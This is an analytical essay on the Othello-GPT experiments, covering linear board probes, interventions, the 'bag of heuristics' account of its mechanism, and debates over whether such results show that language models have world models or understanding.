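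Other groups have obtained similar results. Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found a linear record of the opposing pieces that influences the network's decisions, and reported that it depends on layer depth and model complexity. According to Singh and colleagues, that work found such a record even in a single-layer transformer. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits on networks trained on several variants of the rules. A probe trained for one variant could steer the network's predictions under another almost as well as the probe trained for that other variant.

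Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the linear result made her rethink her position, and that it impressed her even more after she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. She now accepts that the activations capture something task-relevant about the game and that the network uses it to predict moves. She doesn't accept that this settles whether the network has a world model in her more demanding sense.

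### From a board record to an explanation

Together, the experiments establish that Othello-GPT contains a record of the board and uses it to choose moves. They show much less about how the network produces that record. Othello-GPT has too few layers to update the board move by move through a long game. Nanda found that the record is essentially complete by the middle layers, so the network has to compute it from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and for every point in the game at once.

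Nanda and colleagues identified some parts of the computation. In the first layer, the network passes along which squares have been played on, and from then on a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Later layers also carry a linear record of which discs the latest move flipped. Editing only that record shifted the predicted moves towards those of the altered board, reducing the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. These findings show what information is available at different stages, but they don't give a procedure for computing the discs' colours.

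Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network's top moves were first all legal with the layer at which the probes first read all 64 squares correctly. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler methods may be enough late in a game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet edits to the network's board record still changed its predictions as intended in the second half of the game, with an average error of 0.11 against 1.99 without them. The network therefore seems to use the board record alongside other methods of finding legal moves.

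The value of Othello-GPT's record of the board as evidence about other networks depends partly on why training produced it. Nanda estimates that the record takes up about 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, two for each square. That is a large share for one kind of information, but it makes sense because the task depends completely on the board. He notes that the championship version, which had to predict the choices of good players, seems to have a much worse record of the board. He takes the experiment as strong evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model, and thinks that only direct study of language models can show how often it does.

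## How the result became an argument that language models understand

In October 2022 Li and colleagues asked whether language models in general "just memorize a collection of surface statistics" or internally represent whatever produced their data. They drew a conclusion about only one network, reporting evidence that "Othello-GPT maintains a representation of game board states" and uses it to predict moves. They only hoped that their methods would prove useful for text, and they suggested two intermediate steps. Researchers could look for a representation of the board in language models whose training text happens to include game transcripts. They could also generate sentences from an artificial world whose state they know, and check a model's activations against that state.

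In the paper's introduction, Li and colleagues cited Bender and Koller's argument and the theorems of Merrill and colleagues, and summed up the common theme as a worry that good performance might come from memorised surface statistics. But Bender and Koller's main claim was that text doesn't contain the meanings a learner would need. An experiment on activations can test the worry about surface statistics but can't easily test the claim about meaning, yet many later readers took this one to have answered both.

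### The crow at the window

Kenneth Li presented the work to a wider public in January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. His essay in The Gradient begins with a parable, for which he thanks his co-author Martin Wattenberg. Two friends often play Othello near an open window, saying nothing except their moves. A crow outside can hear them but can't see the board. After many visits, the crow starts calling out its own moves, which are almost always legal. The players can't tell from the calls alone how it does this.

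Then one of them, cleaning the windowsill, finds two kinds of birdseed laid out in a grid that matches their last game. During the next game, the crow nudges a seed after each move and looks over the grid before it calls a move. The visiting friend distracts the crow and rearranges some of the seeds. The crow looks back and calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The calls correspond to the test of legal moves, the seeds to the probes and the prank to the interventions. The parable makes the reasoning easy to follow, but it simplifies the experiment. Anyone can see the seeds on the windowsill, whereas the researchers had to train probes, using the true board states as labels, before they could find anything in the activations. The crow also updates its grid one move at a time, which Othello-GPT has too few layers to do, so the parable wrongly suggests that the network shifts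 discs on an inner board.

Li claims only that the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control. He lists things the crow may be missing, such as what makes a good move or the fact that winning makes people happy, and adds, "We make no comment on whether the crow 'understands' what it hears".

Li is less careful about what kind of system the crow stands for, identifying it a few lines later as "a large language model". Othello-GPT has roughly 25 million weights, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and has never processed a sentence. At the end of the essay, Li answers the question in his title by saying that the evidence supports the view that "these language models are developing world models". He may have meant only the networks in his experiment, but the question was about large language models, so it is natural to read the answer that way too. He is more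 cautious in his closing remarks, where he writes that for "real LLMs", researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model behind the text.

### Early reactions

The technology news site The Decoder covered the paper in an article titled *Stochastic parrot or world model?* It described the central debate as whether models learn only surface statistics, "that is, whether they are 'stochastic parrots'", or learn internal representations of the process behind their data, and wrote that the paper "provides arguments for the second position". This definition of a parrot keeps the part of the 2021 phrase that describes a mechanism but omits the part about meaning and intent. Without that part, a successful probe and intervention look like a complete refutation.

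The Decoder's report was otherwise restrained. It compared the result to the discovery of place cells in rats, which showed that brains build models of their surroundings, but called the leap from a game board to natural language difficult. It suggested that if researchers confirmed the results in large language models, these models would belong "somewhere between stochastic parrots and real crows".

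That same January, a LessWrong user called gjm published a post with a bolder title, *Large language models learn to represent the world*, in which "the world" was a board of 64 squares. gjm wrote in the first lines that the researchers had trained "a small GPT model", and that it seemed to have built "what amounts to an internal model of the Othello board's state".

The post also contains an objection that gjm could not refute. In most positions the list of legal moves reveals much of the board, so any network that can predict legal moves must hold information from which a probe could partly reconstruct the board. The interventions would then prove little, because changing what the probe reads might amount to changing the network's list of legal moves, and its predictions would change accordingly.

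The objection has some force early in a game. In the position after E3 and D3, changing the colour of any one of the six discs changes which moves are legal, so the legal moves carry a lot of information about the colours. Late in a game they carry very little. With ten squares empty, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of legal moves, while each of the 54 discs can be black or white. A probe that could use only the legal moves would misread many of those discs, which is hard to reconcile with an average error of 1.7%.

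In a later self-review, written for LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, gjm still thought the paper was important but admitted to not having followed the research since. According to gjm, people constantly claim that language models just push symbols around without any model of the actual world, and the paper is good evidence that even small transformers "can build internal models that aren't just symbol-pushing". This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that no such network could ever build these models, but it is consistent with the view that today's text-trained models happen not to.

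Researchers who study the insides of networks were interested in how Othello-GPT stores the board. Chris Olah correctly predicted the form this would take, but his prediction had no bearing on whether the network understands anything. Nanda, who reported the prediction, titled one part of his post "This is not about world models". He agreed that the obvious inference from Othello-GPT is that a model trained on text may also learn to model the world. He already believed, mainly from using language models, that they learn more than correlations, and he was not sure how much the paper should change anyone's mind about "what actually happens in practice".

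Nanda's example was Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that people had noticed playing legal chess. He thought it might keep a record of the board, but there are simpler methods. A model can locate a piece by finding that piece's most recent move. Chess pieces never change colour, so this shortcut works much better in chess than it would in Othello. Legal chess by a model trained on text is therefore weaker evidence of a board record than legal Othello by Othello-GPT, unless someone also examines the model's internals.

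### Andrew Ng's letter

Andrew Ng argues explicitly from world models to understanding in his letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, which he apparently wrote in 2023 for readers of his education company, DeepLearning.AI. He writes that the question is philosophical because there is no widely agreed scientific test of whether a system really understands. With that caveat, he is comfortable claiming of language models that, "to some extent, they do understand the world".

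His main evidence is Othello-GPT, which he calls "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". He means that the models "figure out what the world really is like rather than blindly parrot words". His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT represents the board, although it received only moves. | The experiment |
| It has therefore built a world model and is not a stochastic parrot. | The experiment, provided that a record of the board counts as a world model and "parrot" means a system with nothing but surface statistics |
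| Models trained on human text also build world models. | Ng has "little doubt", and cites abilities of text-trained models |
| A system whose models of the world are complex enough understands the world to some extent. | Ng's philosophical judgement |
| Text-trained models understand the world to some extent. | Follows if text-trained models build world models that are complex enough |

In his account of the experiment, Ng mentions that the activations capture the board but leaves out the interventions, which are the best evidence that the network uses what the probes find. He also takes the experiment to show that the network discovered "a specific set of rules", which goes beyond what the experiment found. The researchers used the probes to decode the state of each square, but nobody extracted a rule from the network, and its nearly perfect predictions could come from a general rule or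 from a great many partial ones.

Ng's support for the claim about text-trained models comes from outside Othello. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages too, and Ng finds this very hard to explain unless the model understands the world. Another possible explanation is that the model represents sentences in different languages in similar ways when people use them in similar contexts, so training on the English ones carries over to the rest. That would be much more than parroting, but the model might have learned only how languages correspond to each other, without any model of the things they describe.

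The link between having a world model and understanding gets the least support. Ng discusses the Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese handles Chinese text successfully by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a computer likewise only appears to understand. Ng answers with the "systems reply", that the person, the rulebook and the paper might understand together even if no part does, just as no single neuron in his brain understands machine learning. If the reply works, it removes a reason for denying that computers can understand, but it doesn't show that any particular computer does.

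An ordinary Othello program stores the board exactly and consults it before every move, yet few people would credit it with understanding, which is why a separate reason is needed. Ng could answer that the program's model of the board is not complex enough. But Othello-GPT's model covers the same 64 squares less accurately, so it would not be complex enough either. The case for understanding would then rest entirely on what text-trained models represent.

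Other researchers accept some link between world models and understanding, though not always one that supports Ng's argument. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa also judges understanding by whether a system can reliably demonstrate a world model, which he defines as a stable yet flexible framework that lets the system generalise and reason in unfamiliar conditions. An argument that relies on Vafa's criterion must also use his definition, and decoding a board from activations doesn't come close to meeting it.

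Ng also reports that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton agreed with him in a conversation that large language models understand the world. Ng doesn't say that Hinton was relying on Othello-GPT, so the agreement is an expert's opinion on the conclusion and doesn't support the individual steps of the argument. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (January 2024) quotes Hinton from what seems to be the same conversation, saying that some people believe the models understand, "and some people believe they are just stochastic parrots". Quanta's story was about a theory of how large models acquire skills, which is a separate argument from the one based on Othello-GPT.

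### Later uses, from 2023 to 2026

Researchers also used the question of understanding to introduce technical work on Othello. Zhang and colleagues open the abstract of their 2023 study with the debate over whether large models have "genuine understanding of the world as opposed to mere stochastic mimicry". They then report a linear record of the opponent's discs. This finding is relevant to the debate only if such a record is incompatible with mimicry, which depends on how "mimicry" is defined.

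Some popular coverage made a much larger claim. Scientific American reported that a growing number of tests suggest that systems such as GPT develop "internal models of the real world, much as our own brain does". An experiment on Othello could support this only by analogy, and the 2022 study did not compare the network with a brain.

In 2025 The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* covered a study by Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, to predict Othello moves. The error rate was about 50% after training on 2,000 synthetic games and below 0.1% after training on the full set of several million. They also found that the models' internal representations of the board were highly similar, even across different designs.

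Testing several models is an advance on testing a single small network, and the headline is accurate in that some of them are well-known large language models. But the researchers trained them on Othello moves for the study, so the results again concern what a network learns from moves. Models that had first been trained on ordinary text did not consistently do better than models that hadn't, so what they had learned from text seems to have helped little with the board.

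The Decoder also concluded that the study challenges critics who think a system trained on a single type of data can't solve spatial problems, which seems fair. It further claimed that the study addresses the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols get connected to things in the world, because the models learn to associate "C3" with a specific location on the board. This second conclusion is wrong because Othello is symmetric. If every square swaps names with the square opposite it through the centre of the board, so that C3 becomes F6 and vice versa, every legal game remains legal. A network can therefore learn from the moves where C3 lies relative to the other squares, but not which of the two physical squares the name belongs to.

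Researchers now often cite the result more briefly and more cautiously than Ng did. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives Othello-GPT one sentence in a discussion of whether language models are implicit world models. The sentence reports evidence of "emergent world representations" and specifies that it comes from "language models trained on game sequences". Zhu then adds that a model that predicts plausible sequences hasn't necessarily learned accurately what actions lead to. He writes that ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long periods. He cites the 2022 paper as a sign that prediction may produce some representation of the world, and does not use it to argue that language models understand.

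### What Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend

Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who wrote the 2022 paper with three others, proposed a definition of a world model in a July 2025 paper. In its final paragraph they advise against asking the question that Ng had answered, whether a network "understands" its input, because it is "a recipe for (ironically) misunderstandings". They would ask instead whether the network builds a world model as they define it, because experiments can settle that.

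Li and colleagues also expect less of text-trained models than Ng does. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. They speculate that the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a set of local models, each of which applies only in certain contexts. Based on later studies, they accept that even Othello-GPT relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics" as well as its record of the board.

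Their proposal replaces the question about understanding without answering it. A network could fully meet their definition, and people would still disagree about whether it understood anything, because the definition doesn't mention understanding. Ng had made much the same distinction when he called the question philosophical rather than scientific, but he went on to answer it.

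## The view that Othello-GPT learned many local rules instead of a model

A critic can accept that Othello-GPT records the board and relies on that record, but still deny that it has learned the game in any general form. The experiments described so far don't show how the network computes the board from the list of moves. It might combine thousands of rough local rules, a collection that researchers call a bag of heuristics.

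### How the network fills in the board

The main evidence for this view is a forum post from July 2024. jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, asked how Othello-GPT computes the board and how it then reads off the legal moves. (The username belongs to Jennifer Lin, who wrote the post with Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager on a training programme under Neel Nanda.)

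Each layer of the network has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, and 2,048 neurons, which each combine the activations at the current move into a single number. A neuron fires when its number is high. The network has a simple method for recording which squares are occupied. One head in the first layer passes on the square played one move ago, another passes on the square played two moves ago, and the researchers suspected that other heads do the same for the other moves.

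Colours are harder, and for these they found a rule of thumb. A neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the discs belong to the player who has just moved. Squares A4 to D4 run down column 4 from the top edge to the centre. A neuron in the first layer detects part of the condition, and blocks the rule if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves.

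The rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong. If Black plays A4, White moves next, so "theirs" means black.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Discs that flip in this column | B4, C4, D4 afterwards | Squares the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | B4, C4 | black, black, black | none |
| white, black, black | B4 | black, black, black | none |
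| white, black, white | B4 | black, black, white | D4 |
| black, white, black | none | black, white, black | C4 |

In the last case, A4 is legal only if it traps a disc on some other line. The rule is likely to be right partly because every legal move traps something, and a filled column below A4 is a likely place for it. jylin04 and colleagues report that when the rule gets B4 or C4 wrong, the record takes longer to settle, but later layers correct it. They also saw the record of many squares swing back and forth over the first five layers, as it would if it combined the outputs of many fallible rules. The A4 rule did not carry over to the same arrangement of squares elsewhere on the board.

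### How it reads off the legal moves

The study uses the term "board pattern" for each arrangement of discs along a line that makes a move legal, and counts 1,036 of them. To find out whether neurons detect these patterns, the researchers compared firing with the true board in 60,000 positions and gave each neuron an F1 score. Let P be the share of the neuron's firings in which one of its patterns is present, and R the share of positions with such a pattern in which the neuron fires. Then

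F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A neuron that fires in 100 positions, is right in 99 of them and misses one other scores 0.99.

In the second half of the network, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 on a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Neurons of this kind in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including every neuron raised coverage to 90.6%. The true coverage may be higher, because the total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for moves to the four centre squares, where nobody can play. If the percentages are out of 1,036, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the other 960.

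The researchers then switched off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, which lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the others. This specific but weak effect suggests that several neurons contribute to predicting each move. Switching off pattern neurons in the last layer instead raised the probability of the matching move by 15%. These neurons lower the probabilities of legal moves, perhaps to make them more equal, which training on random games rewards.

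Other neurons activate according to how many moves have been played, regardless of which moves they were. jylin04 and colleagues call them clock neurons and suggest that they help the network predict which moves are likely at that stage. For instance, a player cannot legally take a corner in the first few moves.

The post is an interim report. Its best guess is that Othello-GPT has "just a bag of independent heuristics", but it does not rule out that the network also learned a single succinct algorithm. The post also says that heuristics would explain why a network with millions of weights sometimes picks an illegal move when a short program never would.

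The label "heuristics" fits the first half of the study better than the second. The A4 rule is a guess about colours, while a pattern neuron detects exactly the condition that the official rules set for a legal move on one square. This difference limits what the earlier interventions show, because editing the board record replaces the result of the first stage and tests only the second. Even the successful edits to unreachable boards therefore do not show that the network would compute the record correctly in an unusual game.

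### Epicycles and an orrery

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025), Melanie Mitchell writes that if the 2024 study is right, Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery. An orrery is a mechanical model of the solar system that anyone can turn to see where the planets will be. Ptolemy, an ancient astronomer, described the planets' paths with epicycles, which are circles that move along other circles. His system gave mostly accurate predictions but was cumbersome.

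She accepts that the board record is causal and relevant to the task, but her definition also requires a world model to be abstract and efficient to use, and she doubts that a bag of heuristics is either. She thinks such a bag is specific to one version of Othello, and that a network relying on it could not easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

Nobody can run that test on Othello-GPT as it stands, because its vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares. Many ordinary Othello programs with a fixed board size would fail it too, but a programmer could adapt such a program by changing one number. If Othello-GPT has a separate rule for each group of squares, it has no such number, and someone would have to train new rules for the new squares. The example illustrates well what an abstract model would be good for, but Othello-GPT has not failed the test.

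Local rules can also be exact. Melanie Mitchell gives two examples of local heuristics, the A4 rule and a rule that B4 is empty if it does not appear in the list of moves before A4. The second is always correct, because B4 stays empty until someone plays there.

She concluded that the evidence available in February 2025 did not yet strongly support claims that large language models have abstract world models. She thinks people probably use heuristics as well, but suspects that our limited memory, speed and energy force us to find more general models. Machines might need similar constraints. jylin04 and colleagues had a related worry that Othello-GPT seems much too large for its task, which gives it room to memorise rules that a smaller network might have to replace with something more general.

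### What eight layers allow

Othello-GPT can't update the board move by move, because that can take 60 consecutive steps and the network has only eight layers. It also can't save a finished board and continue from there, because each layer can use only what lower layers have computed for earlier moves. If the sixth layer finishes the board for move 30, the network can't use that board for move 31 until the seventh layer, but the sixth layer should already have finished the board for move 31. A component that worked out flips exactly would need its own previous output as input, which the design does not allow.

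The network therefore has to use some parallel shortcut. It must build each new board from half-finished ones, such as a board that is only probably right. In the discussion that followed the 2024 post, some readers doubted that a tidier method would fit into a network of this size. In their view, a bag of heuristics may be close to the best that the design permits, so finding one is weak evidence about whether training favours general solutions.

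A parallel method need not be approximate, however. When people add two long numbers, they carry digits from right to left, one at a time, but a circuit can find every carry at once. In binary, place j generates a carry (gⱼ = 1) if both digits there are 1, and passes on a carry that reaches it (pⱼ = 1) if at least one of them is. A carry therefore arrives at place i exactly when

for some j < i, gⱼ = 1 and pⱼ₊₁ = … = pᵢ₋₁ = 1.

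Each part of an addition circuit makes one small check, and an observer who looked at the parts separately would see no procedure for addition, yet the circuit always adds correctly. An ordinary program for finding legal Othello moves is similar. Its source code may be a few nested loops, but a processor runs it as a long series of local checks, which would look like unrelated rules if they all ran at once. Finding many local checks inside a network therefore does not show that it lacks an algorithm.

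A better question is whether a short description can generate the whole list of rules. The board patterns have such a description: start from any square, go in any of the eight directions, and require one or more enemy discs followed by one of the player's own. Computer scientists apply a similar standard to circuits. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so they consider a family of circuits, one for each size, and ask whether a single program could write out all of them. By this standard, Melanie Mitchell's 10-by-10 board is a larger size, and the same description covers it.

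But the people studying the network came up with that description. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions and does not directly reward a scheme that the rules share. The A4 rule looks less like the product of such a scheme, because it is only roughly right and did not carry over to other squares, but it is the only colour rule that jylin04 and colleagues worked out in detail. So far, the reply is convincing about how the network finds legal moves but unproven about how it finds colours.

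### Later work on the mechanism

In 2025, Karvonen and Rager joined Singh and colleagues in automating the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In the sixth layer, trees with at most four questions in a row explained over 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues think the others probably take part in more distributed computations. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced rule-like neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

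They also tested whether specific neurons support specific patterns. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, switched off the neurons for one, and compared boards that had only that pattern with boards that had only the other. When squares next to the centre were excluded, the move lost more than nine-tenths of its probability in 34% of cases with the targeted pattern, against 8% with the other. The neurons do what their trees describe, but in most cases the network had some other way to keep the move's probability from falling that far.

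Zhiyuan Zhang's master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), found a similar mixture in a smaller network trained on a 6-by-6 board. A neuron can serve several purposes, so Zhang trained replacement parts with many more units, few of them active at a time, hoping each unit would have one meaning. Simple board properties and decision trees described 58.1% of the units in the first layer with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% in the last. With a threshold of 0.90, the figures were 85% and 71%, though many of the trees for the last layer were too deep for a person to follow. Zhang regards the results as consistent with a bag of heuristics in the early layers and more complex reasoning later. Combining 100 trees for each unit gave a good description of about half the units that a single tree could not describe. For the others, the roughly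 700 board properties used may not have included the right ones.

None of this explains how Othello-GPT computes colours, but two other studies suggest that its method is more orderly than independent guesses. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced how the network updated one part of the board in a particular game. Attention heads combined the state computed at earlier moves with the changes made by the latest one, though the researchers do not claim that this holds for every input. Jim Maar's bachelor's project, described in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that attention layers copy each disc's colour from previous moves, which Maar considers a rough approximation. Maar also devised a theory of how the neurons compute flips, then disproved it, and thinks the results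 may be mild evidence against the 2024 account.

Copying the old board and applying the latest changes resembles the rule sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, mₜ), with a half-finished board in place of sₜ₋₁. If the two studies are right, the network has a general method for carrying colours forward, but it is still unclear how it determines which discs flip. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* may help, as it proposes an algorithm by which a network trained on chess games computes its board.

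Other studies examine how the finished record is organised, which is relevant to Melanie Mitchell's demand for abstraction. Linear probes treat the record as 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg rebuilt the record from one set of vectors for the squares and another for the three states in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). They still read the board with 99% accuracy, using 58% as many parameters. The square vectors reflect the board's layout, although nobody gave the network that layout. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are squares that touch it on the board. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself works with separate squares and colours. Many local rules might also produce this layout, since they link squares that are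 close together.

*MetaOthello* describes a network trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares. When the probe directions for one version were rotated to fit those for the other, with a separate rotation for each layer, the two sets matched almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The paper calls the shared structure abstract, and it is, in the sense that it does not depend on which token names which square. But the network had trained on 20 million games of each version, so the experiment does not test Melanie Mitchell's question, which was whether a network could adapt to a version it had not seen.

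### Whether local rules are surface statistics

Othello-GPT does seem to use some surface statistics. The clock neurons seem to rely on corner moves coming late, which is one of Kenneth Li's own examples of a surface statistic. But the A4 rule connects a move to the colours of discs, which are not in the list of moves, and it is usually right because of how trapping works. The pattern neurons follow the rule for legal moves even more closely. Rules can therefore be local and numerous without being superficial.

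The rules' combined accuracy also counts against calling them surface statistics. Garg found that the network's record of the board is far more accurate than guesses that ignore flips. The rules together capture most of what the flips do, even if each rule is rough.

The best argument from Othello-GPT against the "stochastic parrot" view is that a network trained only to predict sequences can come to represent what produced them. The heuristics study therefore does not undermine that argument, but it does undermine Ng's stronger claim that the network discovered the rules of the game. Ng's description fits how the network finds legal moves, but the only rule for disc colour that anyone has worked out in detail is not a rule of Othello.

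The evidence gives more support to critics' prediction that such systems will fail in unfamiliar cases. Rules that work because certain positions are common should do worse when positions are rare. The network's errors fit this prediction but don't prove it. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. But late positions depend on longer histories of flips, so almost any approximate method would struggle with them. Garg's finding that errors become more common after a skipped turn may have a more specific cause. Whether the move number is odd or even normally indicates whose turn it is, and a skipped turn breaks that shortcut. Tests of whether the network treats equivalent games alike, discussed later, address this kind of failure more directly.

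A network can contain both a record of the board and a set of shortcuts. Li and colleagues allow for this in their 2025 definition of a world model, which needs to hold only approximately. When it holds only approximately, they write, the world model may explain only part of what the system does. Freitas similarly recommends looking for several complementary strategies instead of one self-contained model. Melanie Mitchell's comparison of a parrot and an orrery also allows for something between the two. Ptolemy's circles, for example, were cumbersome and wrong about how the planets move, but astronomers used them to predict planets' positions, and the predictions were usually close.

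## What counts as a world model

Part of the disagreement about Othello-GPT is over what "world model" means. Two researchers can accept every experimental result described so far and still disagree about whether the network has one.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model is usually a network that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. The system can use it to try out actions before taking them. A September 2025 article in Quanta Magazine compares this kind of model to a "computational snow globe". People who study the insides of networks usually mean something weaker. According to *MetaOthello*, their working definition is an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data, and keeping this sense separate "dissolves part of the disagreement". The survey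 *World Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes representing the world from predicting its future. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review that discusses Othello, warns that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions.

### The 2025 definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg defined the weaker sense precisely and illustrated it with a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. The table compares the vacuum cleaner with Othello-GPT.

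| Symbol | Robot vacuum cleaner | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W, the world | The living room | The game in progress |
| α, the observation | The camera | Writing down the square of each move |
| X, the data | The camera image | The list of moves |
| Z, the internal state | The controller's activations | The activations after a given layer |
| Y, the output | Commands to the motors | 60 scores, one per move |
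| M, the model | The robot's place on a floor plan | The state of each square |

The network turns X into Z by a function f₁ and then Z into Y by a function f₂. There are two ways to get to M. A person can look at the world and write down its state in simplified form, which is a function φ from W to M. A probe can also read the state from the activations, which is a function g from Z to M. The network contains the world model M if the two agree for every state w of the world:

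g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Both φ and g must be simple, and researchers have to decide in advance what counts as simple. Otherwise anyone could pick an arbitrary g, define φ as whatever g returned, and call the result a world model. A very complicated g would also raise the worry that the probe computes the answer itself. For g, the three authors allow linear functions, the value of a single neuron or a small two-layer network. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, they suggest using a φ that people can understand, and they admit that this is vague.

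Whether Othello-GPT passes depends on how one describes the board. A linear g fails with the labels "black" and "white" but succeeds with "mine" and "yours". *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) treats this sensitivity as a weakness of probes, because the two descriptions are equivalent for anyone who knows whose turn it is. The sensitivity is also useful because it shows which description the network represents in the simpler form.

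The equation only has to hold approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it can be reasonable to credit a network with a world model when g does much better than chance but is far from perfect. That standard would be too lenient for Othello, because Garg got about 80% of squares right from the placement of discs alone, without using the network.

### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

A world model might satisfy the equation only because the data already contained the model. The three authors therefore call a model "learned" only if no comparably simple function can compute M directly from X.

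Their main example is word co-occurrence. Researchers can describe a word by counting how often other words appear near it. If the names of northern cities appear more often near "snow" and those of southern cities near "beach", a weighted sum of the two counts would put the cities in rough order from north to south, without any neural network. Real counts contain rough linear patterns of this kind, including the relation between countries and their capitals. If a network receives such counts and a probe finds a map in its activations, the map may already have been in the counts. The three authors therefore want more evidence before anyone describes the maps of places found in text-trained models as learned.

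A second example comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. If n numbers describe a system's state, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of that state. A network that seems to have discovered the full system may therefore only have put the readings side by side.

Othello-GPT's record of the board is partly learned in this sense. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so the record of empty squares fails the condition. A disc's colour depends on flips, and simple functions of the moves predict it much less accurately. Functions of the moves are hard to compare directly with functions of the activations, because a move list and a set of activations differ in size. The 2025 paper suggests replacing the trained layers with a random function as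 a control. The earlier comparison with a network of random weights did roughly this, and probes read the board far more accurately from the trained network.

A world model might also be easy to compute from the network's output. A network trained to rate the sentiment of a review has to represent sentiment, so finding sentiment inside it is unsurprising. The 2025 definition calls a world model "emergent" only if no simple function can compute it from the output, Y. (Other writers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) This condition corresponds to gjm's 2023 objection that the board might be recoverable from the list of legal moves.

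Different boards can have the same legal moves. Suppose it is Black's turn and four neighbouring squares in a row are empty, white, white and black. Black can play on the empty square. If the second white disc were black instead, Black could still play there, because the move would still trap the first white disc between two black ones. Unless the second disc matters on another line, the legal moves are the same either way, so you can't tell the disc's colour from them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to output the board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board.

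Othello-GPT therefore seems to meet this condition, more clearly late in a game than in the opening. Small differences among its 60 scores could still carry extra information about the board. Training on random games discourages such differences, but a probe trained on the scores alone would test for that information more directly.

A world model can be learned and emergent without affecting the network's output. If the activations had two parts and f₂ used only the second, a perfect record of the board in the first part would not affect the output. A world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines all of it.

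For Othello-GPT, the relevant aspect is which moves rank highest, and the edits to the board record show that the record largely determines this. The three authors also recommend testing causality with activations that no real input would produce, as the edits to unreachable boards did. The record is probably not causally complete. In Nanda's first trials, newly legal moves usually scored lower than moves that were already legal, so the exact scores seem to depend on something besides the edited record.

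The original edits also don't fit the definition perfectly. In a transformer, Z should include the activations for every move at a given layer, because later layers use all of them. Li and colleagues changed only the activations for the latest move, but at several layers. The 2025 paper treats this as a series of partial edits and points out that editing a single layer also had some effect. This is a reasonable answer, though a single edit covering every move would be a cleaner test.

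Finally, a world model is "local" if it works only for some states of the world. The three authors mention a language model that kept track of objects in short descriptions of actions, but there was no evidence that this record affected how it handled other text. This limit matters less for Othello-GPT, because all its data come from one small world.

### Recording a state and predicting changes

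The 2025 definition requires a network to record the current state, but not to work out what an action would do. The paper leaves actions to future work and calls its criteria "relatively weak". It allows for heuristics alongside a world model, so Othello-GPT's local rules do not disqualify it. But accurate predictions alone would not qualify a network. A program could predict noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and according to the paper, it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

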